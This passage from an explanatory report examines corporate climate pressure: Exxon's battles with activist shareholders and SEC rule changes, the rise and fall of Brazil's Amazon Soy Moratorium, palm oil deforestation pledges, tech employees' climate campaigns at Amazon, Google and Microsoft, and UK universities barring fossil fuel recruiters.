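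In January 2024 Exxon sued Follow This and Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, in a federal court in Texas to keep another climate resolution off its ballot. The resolution asked Exxon to cut emissions faster. Companies seeking to exclude a resolution normally went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The two investors withdrew their proposal, but Exxon continued the suit, claiming a "responsibility to fight back" against an "extreme agenda". The judge dismissed the case that June, after Arjuna promised not to file such proposals at Exxon again.

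Filing a resolution costs very little, but defending a federal lawsuit can cost a small investor more than its Exxon shares are worth. Majority Action (2024), a shareholder advocacy group, called the suit an "unprecedented attack" and urged investors to vote against the whole board. Most declined. Joseph Hooley, the lead independent director, still received 87 percent support, and most of the others received about 96 or 97 percent, according to PRI's *Board member vote at ExxonMobil*. Many of the investors who had removed directors over poor returns evidently would not do so over a lawsuit.

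Grogan-Fenn (2026) reports in *ExxonMobil* that Exxon faced no shareholder resolutions in 2025, after facing at least four at every annual meeting since 2016. The lawsuit presumably deterred some investors, although falling support for resolutions and changes at the SEC had also made filing less attractive.

Exxon then turned to its individual shareholders, many of whom never vote. In September 2025 it got the SEC's approval for a programme that lets them give a standing instruction to vote with the board. Exxon casts these votes on about the day it publishes its proxy statement. In 2026 that was seven weeks before the meeting, before most shareholders could have heard opposing arguments. Participants can override the instruction by voting themselves, and can exclude contested elections and mergers from it.

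By March 2026 more than 100,000 shareholders, holding about 150 million shares, had joined the programme. Of those shares, 119 million will be voted with the board even in a contested election, which is more than Karsner's margin of 73 million votes in 2021. Some participants would have voted with the board anyway, so the programme adds fewer than 119 million votes, but it could still decide a close contest.

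The City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System, a Florida pension fund, challenged the programme in court. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2025) names Hietala and Karsner among the defendants. New York City's comptroller, acting for the city's police pension fund, filed a shareholder resolution asking Exxon to offer other standing instructions, including one to vote against management. The resolution, reproduced in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*, calls the programme "robo-voting" and notes that Exxon itself criticised automatic voting in 2019. Exxon replied that the changes were unworkable and illegal. The resolution got 23.5 percent of the vote in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026).

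At the same meeting, shareholders approved moving Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, with 71.2 percent in favour in the final count. Exxon, which has had its headquarters in Texas since 1989, argued that the state's judges and lawmakers understood its business better. *Exxon Wins Shareholder Backing for Legal Move to Texas* (Dang and Kumar, 2026) reports that ISS and Glass Lewis opposed the move because it could weaken shareholders' rights. A 2025 Texas law lets companies require a minimum stake before a shareholder can sue. Exxon said it did not plan to raise its own threshold, though a future board could decide otherwise.

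BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which now hold 22 percent of Exxon's shares, probably did not all follow the proxy advisers in opposing the move this time. Only 29 percent of the vote went against it, so if all three had opposed it, almost no one else could have. In 2021 the same managers had given Engine No. 1 its majority.

### The decline of climate resolutions

Exxon is part of a wider trend. Shareholders at US companies submitted 951 resolutions of all kinds in 2025 and about 789 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026). Environmental resolutions fell faster, from 182 in 2024 to 138 in 2025 and 97 in 2026, while those about AI rose slightly to 20. No environmental resolution won a majority in 2025 or 2026, whereas climate resolutions passed at both Exxon and Chevron in 2021. Environmental resolutions averaged 16 percent support in the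 2026 season, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

Changes at the SEC are part of the explanation. Its Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's resolution in its own proxy statement, which goes to every shareholder at the company's expense. The rule also lists grounds for leaving a resolution out. A company that wanted to do so would ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed that one of the grounds applied, and if they did, they promised not to recommend any action against it. In February 2025 the staff withdrew guidance that favoured shareholders. On 17 November they announced that they would stop giving their views on nearly all such requests during the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown.

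Companies still had to notify the SEC, but most then received a letter saying the staff would not object to the exclusion. Shareholder advocates feared that companies would exclude many more resolutions. Zepralka and colleagues, who are lawyers at a firm that advises companies, found no material increase in the rate of exclusion and noted that many companies worried about lawsuits if they left a resolution out without the SEC's agreement. The drop in numbers therefore came mainly from shareholders submitting fewer resolutions.

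Follow This had already lost more than half of its vote at Exxon by 2023, so the SEC's new approach can't have caused the collapse in support. High oil profits had made it harder to argue that oil companies were neglecting their investors, and Republican states were punishing financial firms they accused of boycotting the industry. The SEC added to the pressure in February 2025 with guidance suggesting that large investors that press a company's management for change might have to file much more detailed reports on their holdings. Many index fund managers then became more guarded in meetings with companies.

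In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers. Their advice seems to matter. Environmental resolutions that ISS, one such adviser, supported in 2026 averaged 33 percent of the vote, which is far from a majority but more than the 14 percent averaged by those it opposed. Some of that gap may exist because ISS supports better resolutions, which would have won more votes anyway.

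The SEC's staff later decided to stop responding to companies' requests to exclude resolutions, and on 16 September 2026 the commission proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. The SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority and that state law and companies' own rules should decide when shareholders can put a resolution on the ballot. It also wants to end the filing of notices that let shareholders publicise their case without seeking proxies. Majority Action used this kind of notice against Exxon's board in 2024. Ceres asked the SEC in November to withdraw the plan to abolish the rule, and McRitchie (2026) published arguments in *Lobby Day* for investors to take to Congress. At the start of December the commission had not adopted the proposal.

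If the SEC adopts its proposed change to Rule 14a-8, a fund with $30 million to spend will still be able to nominate directors at Exxon, because the rule does not cover contested elections. A small shareholder will be able to get a climate resolution on the ballot only if Texas law or Exxon's own rules provide for it.

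## The Amazon Soy Moratorium and palm oil pledges

A grain trader can refuse soy from newly cleared forest and still have plenty to sell, whereas ExxonMobil could hardly stop selling oil. In 2006 the companies that bought about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed to refuse soy from newly cleared forest. Their agreement, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, lasted almost twenty years. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, call it the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever, though Reis works for WWF-Brazil, a conservation group that helped oversee it. The traders abandoned it in early 2026, after Brazil's largest soy-producing state made membership expensive.

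### From McDonald's to the grain traders

In the spring of 2006 Greenpeace published a report, *Eating Up the Amazon*, that linked chicken sold in Europe to deforestation in Brazil through the soy in chicken feed. It blamed three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM. Few shoppers had heard of Bunge, and they could not easily boycott an ingredient in feed, but most knew McDonald's.

McDonald's and Walmart decided to stop using soy grown on cleared Amazon forest, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015). They and other well-known brands then pressured soy traders. In July 2006, the trade associations for Brazil's vegetable oil producers and grain exporters announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon.

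In Johnston's rule, *C* was tiny for McDonald's, because chickens grow just as well on soy from old fields. It was also fairly small for the traders, who could expect the Amazon's harvest to keep growing because ranchers and farmers had already cleared between 9.7 and 15 million hectares that could grow soy. The harvest rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to UC Santa Barbara.

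### How the traders checked the farms

The first agreement covered land cleared after 24 July 2006. The traders later moved the cut-off to 22 July 2008 to match a revision of the Forest Code, the Brazilian law on how much forest a landowner must keep. They renewed the moratorium every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the monitoring. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Each year the group commissioned maps of the Amazon's soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite records of deforestation. If soy was growing on land cleared after the cut-off, the group looked up the farm in a public registry of rural properties and sometimes sent someone to visit. It then put the offending farms on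 a list that traders had to check before buying.

Under the moratorium, a farmer whom Cargill turned away would have the same trouble selling to Bunge. The traders also shared the cost of monitoring and used government data that environmental groups already trusted.

The monitoring system ignored clearings of less than 25 hectares and, in most years, municipalities with less than 5,000 hectares of soy. But according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, the area it monitored contained 98 percent of the Amazon's soy in the 2018–19 season. By the time of Heilmayr and colleagues' study, the working group had found 64,316 hectares of soy grown in violation of the rules, or 1.4 percent of the Amazon's soy.

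### How much forest the moratorium saved

The first major evaluation, *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015), found that in the two years before the agreement, nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1 percent, although the area planted with soy had grown by 1.3 million hectares.

This is strong evidence that farmers stopped planting soy on newly cleared land, but weaker evidence that the moratorium saved forest, because ranchers could clear the trees while soy farmers took over old pasture. The government was also cracking down on deforestation during these years, and crop prices fell in the late 2000s. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon had been falling since 2004, two years before the traders agreed to the moratorium.

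Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate the moratorium's effect from other influences on deforestation. They used satellite data to determine whether and when each forested point on a grid, with points two kilometres apart, lost its trees between 2002 and 2016. Their main comparison used 279,360 points in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado, a partly forested savanna that the moratorium did not cover. Only some of the points had soil and climate suitable for soy.

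They then estimated the moratorium's effect as

effect = (*A*ₛ − *A*ₙ) − (*C*ₛ − *C*ₙ).

Each term is the change in the yearly deforestation rate after 2006. *A* stands for the Amazon, *C* for the Cerrado, *s* for land suitable for soy, and *n* for land that is not. The first bracket removes the effect of anything that affected the whole Amazon, such as more inspectors. The second removes the effect of anything that affected soy land in both regions, such as a fall in the price of soy.

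In the Amazon, the annual deforestation rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy land than on other land. In the Cerrado the difference was 0.42 points, so subtraction gives an effect of 0.56 points. When the researchers estimated the effect in a single calculation that allowed for differences between states and municipalities, they got 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32.

After 2006, 1.1 percent of the forest on the Amazon's soy land disappeared each year. Without the moratorium, the figure would have been almost 1.8 percent. Over ten years, deforestation was 35 percent lower than it would have been, a difference of 18,000 square kilometres, or about the size of Kuwait. The margin of error is wide, at 9,000 square kilometres either way.

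The method could still mislead if another policy had affected soy land in the Amazon especially strongly. The obvious candidates are a government blacklist of the worst municipalities and a rule that denied farm loans to landowners who broke forest laws. Heilmayr and colleagues tested for both and still found an effect. Brazil's soy growers reject this conclusion. Barros (2026) reports in *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* that their association, Aprosoja, cited its own study in court to argue that the pact had not reduced deforestation, and that academics disputed it. Aprosoja has an interest in the answer, and the two evaluations that favour the moratorium share three authors, so they are not independent of each other.

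### Satellites, registries and inspectors

Heilmayr and colleagues found that the moratorium reduced deforestation only where violations could be detected. They compared soy land monitored by the working group with unmonitored land, and land on the property registry with unregistered land.

| What applied to the land | Change in yearly deforestation rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Property registry, without the moratorium | No significant change |
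| Moratorium, without monitoring or registry | No significant change |
| Moratorium and monitoring | −1.14 |
| Moratorium and property registry | −1.15 |
| Moratorium, monitoring and property registry | −1.53 |

Some of this pattern may reflect which farmers chose to register, because those who wanted to sell to the big traders had more reason to. But the registry alone had no detectable effect, and a threat to refuse soy had none where no one was monitoring.

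The supposedly private agreement therefore depended on the government's satellites and registry. Government policy also reduced deforestation more than the moratorium did. Heilmayr and colleagues credit the moratorium with about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on the Amazon's soy land, and cite earlier research that found public policies had cut deforestation by 54 percent. Across the Brazilian Amazon, yearly deforestation fell from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,500 in 2012. By 2019 it had more than doubled to 9,800, with the moratorium still in force.

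The traders were sometimes stricter than federal inspectors, though. Inspectors can forbid farming on illegally cleared land, but Gibbs and colleagues found that they had not done so on roughly half of the registered properties with sizeable recent clearings. In Mato Grosso, the state that grew 85 percent of the Amazon's soy, at least 627 soy farms had cleared forest illegally since the moratorium began, while the traders had excluded only 115. Gibbs and colleagues infer that farmers took the moratorium more seriously than the law. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The moratorium applied only to the part of a farm where soy was growing, so a farmer could illegally clear another part for cattle and still sell soy to Cargill.

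### Leakage into the Cerrado

About half of the Cerrado is already farmland, and the law protects the rest less strictly than it protects the Amazon. If traders refused to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon, farmers might clear the Cerrado instead. Between 2007 and 2013, 11 to 23 percent of each year's new soy fields in the Cerrado replaced native vegetation. In the eastern Cerrado, where soy was spreading fastest, the share was nearly 40 percent.

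These figures show where the moratorium did not apply, but soy might have spread through the Cerrado even without the moratorium. If farmers were crossing the boundary to escape the rules, deforestation should have risen most on the soy land just outside the Amazon. Heilmayr and colleagues found no such rise. They also looked for ranchers who had sold their pastures to soy farmers and then cleared new forest for their cattle, and again found no significant increase in such clearing.

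Their method cannot detect leakage over longer distances. If the moratorium made soy slightly scarcer, the world price would rise a little, giving farmers thousands of kilometres away more reason to clear land. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge later evidence, from Villoria and colleagues (2022), that some of the pressure may have moved to the Cerrado. The Amazon's soy harvest grew rapidly, which suggests any shortage was small. Leakage therefore probably cancelled some, but not most, of the benefit, although nobody has measured the effect on forests worldwide.

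Traders still buy from farmers who clear the Cerrado. In October, Ojeda (2026) reported in *Bunge, Cofco, ADM and CHS traded soybeans with farmer cited for deforestation* that the four companies had done business with a farmer after Brazil's environmental agency found 1,800 hectares of unauthorised clearing on one of his farms. The farm was in Piauí, an eastern state that the moratorium never covered.

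### How the moratorium fell apart

The Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80 percent of their land as forest and lets them clear the rest. The moratorium applied to both legal and illegal clearing, so a farmer who followed the law could still end up on the traders' list. Growers complained that foreign companies were overruling Brazil's elected lawmakers, and in 2019 members of President Jair Bolsonaro's government took up the complaint.

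Opponents of the moratorium seem to have cared more about the principle than the money. Rausch and colleagues estimate that ending the moratorium frees about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land for soy, mostly on farms that don't grow it. Existing soy farms already had enough eligible land to expand the Amazon's soy area by almost 20 percent. Rausch and colleagues suspect that part of the opposition came from people who profit by clearing forest and selling the land.

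The opponents attacked the traders partly through state tax law. In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law denying tax breaks to companies that joined agreements that went beyond legal requirements. Left-wing parties challenged this and similar state laws in the Supreme Court. Justice Flávio Dino suspended the Mato Grosso law in December 2024, but in April 2025 he allowed its main provision to take effect from 1 January 2026 (Fachin, 2025, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*).

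The second attack used competition law. In August 2025 the head of investigations at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium immediately while CADE investigated whether they had formed a cartel. Abiove, the vegetable oil association, went to court to stop the order. In late September CADE postponed the suspension until 1 January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Amazon Soy Moratorium*. In November Dino froze all court and administrative cases about the moratorium nationwide with an order published as the STF's *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025).

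The freeze paused CADE's case but did not stop the tax law from taking effect. Abiove, whose members include Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus and China's COFCO, withdrew from the moratorium in January. Traders outside the association, such as Amaggi and Glencore, also left. Abiove said that any company could stay in the pact and give up its tax breaks. By July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

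Mato Grosso had made the promise more expensive to keep, and traders could hardly avoid its tax law by buying elsewhere, because so much of the Amazon's soy comes from the state. Breaking the promise had also probably become less risky since 2006. Europe, where Greenpeace had embarrassed McDonald's, now takes less than 14 percent of Brazil's soy exports, according to a figure quoted in NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*. China is the biggest customer.

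### The Supreme Court's ruling and what is left

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled the moratorium constitutional and ordered CADE to close its proceedings (Richter 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). But it also upheld the tax laws. Dino called this a balance that lets companies choose their soy suppliers and states choose whom to subsidise. According to Macia (2026, *STF valida moratória da soja*), three justices thought CADE should judge the pact, while the court's president, Edson Fachin, objected that states should not use taxes to punish companies for protecting more than the law requires.

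Traders can therefore revive the moratorium, but they would have to pay for it. Abiove welcomed the ruling and referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). Mato Grosso's growers promised to fight any replacement. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

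The ruling removed the antitrust threat, which the climate alliances of banks and insurers never did before they closed. The suspicion had some basis. If buyers of 90 percent of a crop jointly refuse certain farmers, those farmers have almost no other buyers, and a group with that much power could also hold down prices. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices that farmers received inside and outside the moratorium area, which is good evidence that the traders did not hold prices down. De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*, add that CADE overlooked the benefits to society. But the wide membership that made the pact effective also made it look like a cartel, and a joint pledge by AI labs could raise the same suspicion.

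Most of the traders that left still have their own pledges to reduce deforestation. Rausch and colleagues expect these to work less well than the moratorium. If each company applies its own standard, one trader can sell deforestation-free soy to Europe while another sells soy from newly cleared land to buyers with looser requirements. The researchers would prefer a shared replacement that keeps the 2008 cut-off, perhaps based on a public list of farms that have not cleared forest since then.

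Without a replacement, they project an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. That equals about 17 percent of the Brazilian Amazon's deforestation over the past decade and would release roughly as much greenhouse gas as Canada emits in a year. The projection assumes that ending the moratorium will undo what adopting it achieved. WWF's Swiss branch funded the research. No surge had appeared by August, when Sá Pessoa reported that deforestation under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had reached its lowest level in a decade. But the traders had left the moratorium only seven months earlier, and turning forest into a soy field can take years.

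### Kit Kat, Wilmar and palm oil

The soy moratorium became a model for other industries, including Brazilian beef and Asian palm oil, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). Palm oil is used in chocolate, biscuits and shampoo, and most of it comes from Indonesia and Malaysia, where growers had cleared large areas of rainforest to plant oil palms.

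In March 2010 Greenpeace released a parody of a Kit Kat advertisement in which an office worker unwraps the chocolate bar and bites into an orangutan's finger. Nestlé, which makes Kit Kat, had YouTube remove the video for breach of copyright. The removal drew far more attention to the video, and angry comments filled the company's Facebook page. Greenpeace wanted Nestlé to stop buying palm oil from Sinar Mas, an Indonesian group that it accused of destroying rainforest. Nestlé quickly ended its direct purchases, and in May it promised to remove suppliers linked to deforestation from its whole supply chain. Golden Agri-Resources, Sinar Mas's palm oil company, adopted its own forest policy the next year.

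Wilmar, a Singapore company that handled more than a third of the world's palm oil trade, made the biggest concession in December 2013. Campaigners had attacked it for years, and large customers such as Unilever were also pressing it. That June, smoke from fires in Indonesia had covered Singapore. Wilmar promised no deforestation, no new planting on peat (which releases huge amounts of carbon when drained) and no exploitation of workers or local people. The policy covered its suppliers as well as its own plantations, so a grower who wanted to sell to Wilmar had to stop clearing forest on all its land.

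Other traders followed. By 2020, companies with similar policies owned 83 percent of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, according to the research group Chain Reaction Research. Because the refiners made these promises separately, competition authorities had less to object to, but growers faced differing standards and no single list of excluded farms.

The older approach was certification, in which an auditor checks a plantation and its owner can then sell the oil as sustainable. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson et al., 2018) compared plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, the main scheme, with uncertified ones between 2001 and 2015. Certified plantations lost 6.6 percent of their remaining forest a year, a third less than the estimated 9.8 percent they would have lost without certification.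 But most owners sought certification when they had little forest left to clear, and by 2015 certified land held less than 1 percent of the forest remaining on Indonesia's palm plantations. Certification had no detectable effect on fires or on forest loss on peat.

Deforestation for palm oil in Indonesia fell after the pledges. Gaveau and colleagues (2022), in *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion and lower oil prices*, found that new planting peaked in 2009 and 2012 and then declined. By 2017–2019 the country's forest loss was below its level before 2004. But the price of palm oil also fell, and a 1 percent drop in price was associated with about a 1 percent drop in new industrial plantations. In 2011 the government had also stopped issuing new permits to clear primary forest and peatland. The pledges probably helped, but the evidence that they did is much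 weaker than Heilmayr and colleagues' evidence for the soy moratorium, because prices and policy changed at about the same time.

The 83 percent figure understates the problem of palm oil buyers without a pledge. Between 2001 and 2019, growers converted an average of about 150,000 hectares of forest directly to palm each year, equal to around 1 percent of the total area planted by 2019. Refiners outside the pledges could easily process the output from one year's converted land. They can sell the oil in India and China, where campaigners have less influence over food companies, or in Indonesia itself, which requires fuel suppliers to blend palm oil into diesel.

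### Few traders and plenty of cleared land

Both campaigns could reach many growers through a few companies. Gibbs and colleagues attribute the soy moratorium's success partly to the fact that a few buyers controlled both soy purchases and loans to farmers. Palm fruit spoils within a day or two of harvest, so growers have to sell it to a nearby mill, and the mills depend on a few large refiners. In Brazil, this concentration later helped the moratorium's opponents, because the state of Mato Grosso could break the agreement by changing the taxes of the same few companies.

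Traders could also keep their promises without selling less, as long as growers had other land to use. The eastern Cerrado has the same crop and many of the same traders, but Gibbs and colleagues found less than 2 million hectares of cleared land there that suited soy. A ban on new clearing would soon have limited the harvest. That may be one reason the traders never extended the moratorium to the Cerrado, despite years of requests from environmental groups.

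Finally, campaigners could check the promises using satellite images, which show newly cleared forest but could not show a coal mine's insurance. Campaigners also need to know who owns the land and where its crop goes. This is harder with palm oil because a mill may press fruit from hundreds of small farms together.

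## Climate pressure from tech workers and from graduates refusing fossil fuel jobs

Since 2018, employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft have pressed their employers to cut emissions and drop oil companies as customers. Engineers can be harder for a company to replace than farmers were for soy traders, particularly engineers who know how its systems work. Students have tried to apply similar pressure from outside by refusing to work for the fossil fuel industry or the firms that serve it.

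### Amazon

Amazon pays many of its office staff partly in shares, so they can file shareholder resolutions. In December 2018, 28 current and former employees did so, according to EcoWatch's *4,500+ Amazon Employees Call on the Company to Take Climate Action*. They wanted Amazon to report on how it would reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and prepare for disruption from climate change. The next spring their group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, published an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board. The Seattle technology site GeekWire reported more than 7,600 signatures shortly before the annual meeting in May, and the total later passed 8,000. The signatories also asked Amazon to stop helping oil companies find new deposits. Amazon opposed the resolution, which got about 30 percent of the vote.

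The group then called a walkout for 20 September 2019, the day of a worldwide climate strike, and more than a thousand employees said they would join. On 19 September Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net-zero emissions by 2040, together with an order for 100,000 electric delivery vans.

The walkout very likely influenced the date of the announcement. Its influence on the contents is less certain, because a company doesn't decide to buy 100,000 vans in a couple of weeks. But the employees had been pressing since the previous December, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech's eco-pledges aren't slowing its pursuit of Big Oil* (2019) credited employee activism, along with outside pressure, for the emissions promises at all three companies. The pledge met only some of the workers' demands. They had wanted zero emissions by 2030, and Bezos refused to stop doing business with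 oil companies.

Fortune (2020) reported that in January 2020 more than 300 Amazon employees criticised the company's climate record in a blog post under their names and job titles, despite a company policy that they said put their jobs at risk. Amazon did not fire the whole group, but that April it fired two of the organisers, the designers Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had also taken up warehouse workers' complaints about safety in the pandemic. Amazon said they had broken internal policies. Tim Bray, a vice president and one of its most senior engineers, resigned in protest.

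A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law, found the firings illegal (Day, 2021, *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*). The board said it would bring a case unless Amazon settled, and Amazon did so in September 2021 (Axios, 2021, *Amazon settles with fired tech workers who criticized company*). Cunningham and Costa said the settlement required Amazon to pay their lost wages and to post a notice telling its tech and warehouse workers that it can't fire them for organising, GeekWire reported.

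They called this a win, and legally it was. But two people's wages are a trivial expense for Amazon, and for seventeen months its other employees had seen what could happen to organisers. The law may also protect other climate campaigners less well. It covers employees who act together over working conditions, so supporting the warehouse workers probably strengthened the two women's case. A designer who objects only to her employer's customers would have a weaker one.

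### Google

Google's staff had already made the company give up a Pentagon AI contract in 2018. In November 2019, more than a thousand of them signed a letter asking it to end contracts with fossil fuel companies, among other demands. The year before, Google had announced plans to become a major supplier of computing to the oil industry, according to JPT, a petroleum engineers' journal.

In May 2020 Google said it would no longer build custom AI tools to speed up oil and gas extraction (O'Brien 2020, *Google says it won't build AI tools for oil and gas drillers*). Most coverage linked this to a Greenpeace report on the three companies' oil contracts. Oil IT Journal's *Google quits AI for oil and gas* points out that the announcement came before the report was published, but Google evidently knew the report was coming, because Greenpeace included the decision in it. It is unclear how much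 the staff letter contributed.

For Google, *C* in Johnston's rule was tiny. NS Energy reported that Google Cloud earned about $65 million from oil and gas in 2019, around 1 percent of its revenue. That income fell 11 percent during the year, while Google Cloud's total revenue grew by more than half. The oil price had also just collapsed, so drillers had little money to spend on software.

The promise was also narrow, ruling out custom tools for extraction but leaving Google free to sell oil companies its ordinary cloud services. Google Cloud later became a partner of Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company. In November 2022, six Aramco scientists won a Google Cloud "emissions hackathon" with a way to find and repair leaks in gas pipelines, according to The Intercept (2023), and Google defended the partnership as helping Aramco "protect the environment". Repairing leaks cuts emissions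 but also leaves Aramco with more gas to sell.

### Microsoft's oil contracts

The Microsoft campaign lasted longer, and former employees have described it in unusual detail. Two of them, Holly Alpine and Drew Wilkinson, started a small sustainability group in 2017 that grew to nearly 10,000 members, according to the climate news outlet Drilled. At a staff meeting in September 2019, an employee asked the chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether it was ethical to help oil companies extract more oil. Nadella replied that those companies were investing in cleaner energy. That month employees also published a letter demanding zero emissions by 2030, zero contracts to accelerate extraction, and zero funding for lobbyists who deny climate change (WinBuzzer, 2019).

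In January 2020 Microsoft promised to be "carbon negative" by 2030, which means removing more carbon from the air than it emits. This went further on emissions than the letter had asked. Wilkinson was delighted and thought the staff's pressure had "worked". He and the others then did not press the company about its oil contracts for almost two years, waiting to see what it would do. During that time Microsoft announced a series of new oil partnerships.

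Late in 2021 some Microsoft employees wrote to the company's leadership about "enabled emissions", their term for the carbon that Microsoft's technology helps customers release. They calculated that one deal, to help Exxon produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico, could add more than six times as much carbon as Microsoft planned to remove that year. The claim is plausible, since burning that much oil would release about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while Microsoft's footprint in fiscal 2021 was 13.8 million. But the estimate is an upper limit, because Exxon could have drilled some of those wells without Microsoft.

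Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, met Alpine and two colleagues that December and seemed to agree with most of their recommendations. In March 2022 the company published energy principles under which it would build specialised extraction tools only for companies that had promised net-zero emissions by 2050. Alpine was told that staff advocacy was part of the reason, and Microsoft's chief sustainability officer later acknowledged in writing that the group had helped shape the principles.

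The condition was easy to satisfy. An oil company's target only had to cover emissions from producing its oil and gas, which can be less than 15 percent of the total. Customers also did not have to show that they were on course to meet their targets. Exxon had announced a target of this kind two months earlier.

Darryl Willis, who ran Microsoft's energy business, told employees in November 2022 that he would give them a breakdown of its revenue and a plan for moving it away from oil. Alpine says employees received neither. She and a colleague resigned in January 2024, and a shareholder resolution filed on behalf of her and another former employee in 2025 got 8.8 percent of the vote, according to As You Sow's *Microsoft Corp* (2025).

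In E&E News' *Microsoft, striving for zero CO2, steers millions into oil*, a Microsoft engineer said the company was only "willing to throw its weight around where it doesn't interfere with their customers". The results of staff pressure mostly support him. Bill Weihl, a former sustainability director at Google and Facebook who now runs the advocacy group ClimateVoice, credits Microsoft's staff with getting the company to back the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which funded clean energy, and with prompting an audit of the trade associations it belongs to. Neither step required Microsoft to turn away business from oil companies.

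### Emissions since the promises

Staff made more progress on the companies' own emissions than on their oil contracts, at least on paper. The AI boom has since pushed those emissions up. The figures for Amazon and Google come from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*, and Microsoft's come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

| Company | Promise | Emissions in 2019 or fiscal 2020 | Emissions in 2025 or fiscal 2025 | Change |
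|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 51 million tonnes | 80.9 million tonnes | +58% |
| Google | Half of 2019 emissions by 2030 | 10 million tonnes | 18.8 million tonnes | +82% |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | 12.9 million tonnes | 20.3 million tonnes | +58% |

None of this counts the oil that their customers produce.

The promises might still have done some good if emissions would otherwise have grown faster. Google used about 3.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), yet its emissions less than doubled. Emissions from its own operations fell by 2 percent in 2025, according to Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026). The overall increase came largely from the factories that make its chips and servers.

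The power grids that supply Microsoft released 12 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to meet its demand in fiscal 2025. Microsoft reports only 2.7 million tonnes for its electricity, because it subtracts the clean electricity it has contracted to buy. If all those contracts had led to new wind and solar farms, they would have avoided more than 9 million tonnes, nearly half of the total footprint it reports. Some of the farms would have been built anyway, so the true saving is smaller. The saving isn't all due to staff pressure either, since Microsoft was already charging its divisions for their emissions before 2020.

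Microsoft's reported emissions rose 25 percent in its latest year, but part of the increase came from more honest accounting. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* explains that the company stopped counting a kind of renewable energy certificate that doesn't lead to new clean power. If its reported electricity emissions had stayed at the previous year's level, the total would have risen by about 10 percent.

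Microsoft is still moving in the wrong direction for a company that plans to be carbon negative in four years, and it is now becoming a customer of the oil industry as well as a supplier. Chevron is building enough gas-fired generation in West Texas to power more than 2 million homes, all of it for Microsoft's data centres (Blum 2026, *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil*).

### Keeping recruiters off campus

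Students risk less than employees because they can turn down an oil company before they depend on its salary. In Britain, the student campaigning charity People & Planet asks university careers services to end their relationships with oil, gas and mining companies. Birkbeck, part of the University of London, was the first to agree, in September 2022, according to *Birkbeck, University of London becomes first higher education institution to adopt Fossil Free Careers* by Fergus Green (2022), one of the charity's organisers.

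By December 2024, ten UK universities had banned fossil fuel recruiters from careers fairs, according to Barber's *Ten UK universities ban fossil fuel companies from recruiting at careers fairs*. People & Planet's *Fossil Free Careers* now lists twelve, out of roughly 150 in the country. The twelfth, Roehampton, keeps the industry out of careers fairs, networking events and advertising space, according to The Ecologist's *Roehampton joins fossil fuel career boycott*. The University of Stirling's *Should fossil fuel recruiters be welcome at career fairs?* reports that the university's students' union passed a motion in 2024 asking for a similar policy, after years of sit-ins and blockades at careers fairs across Britain.

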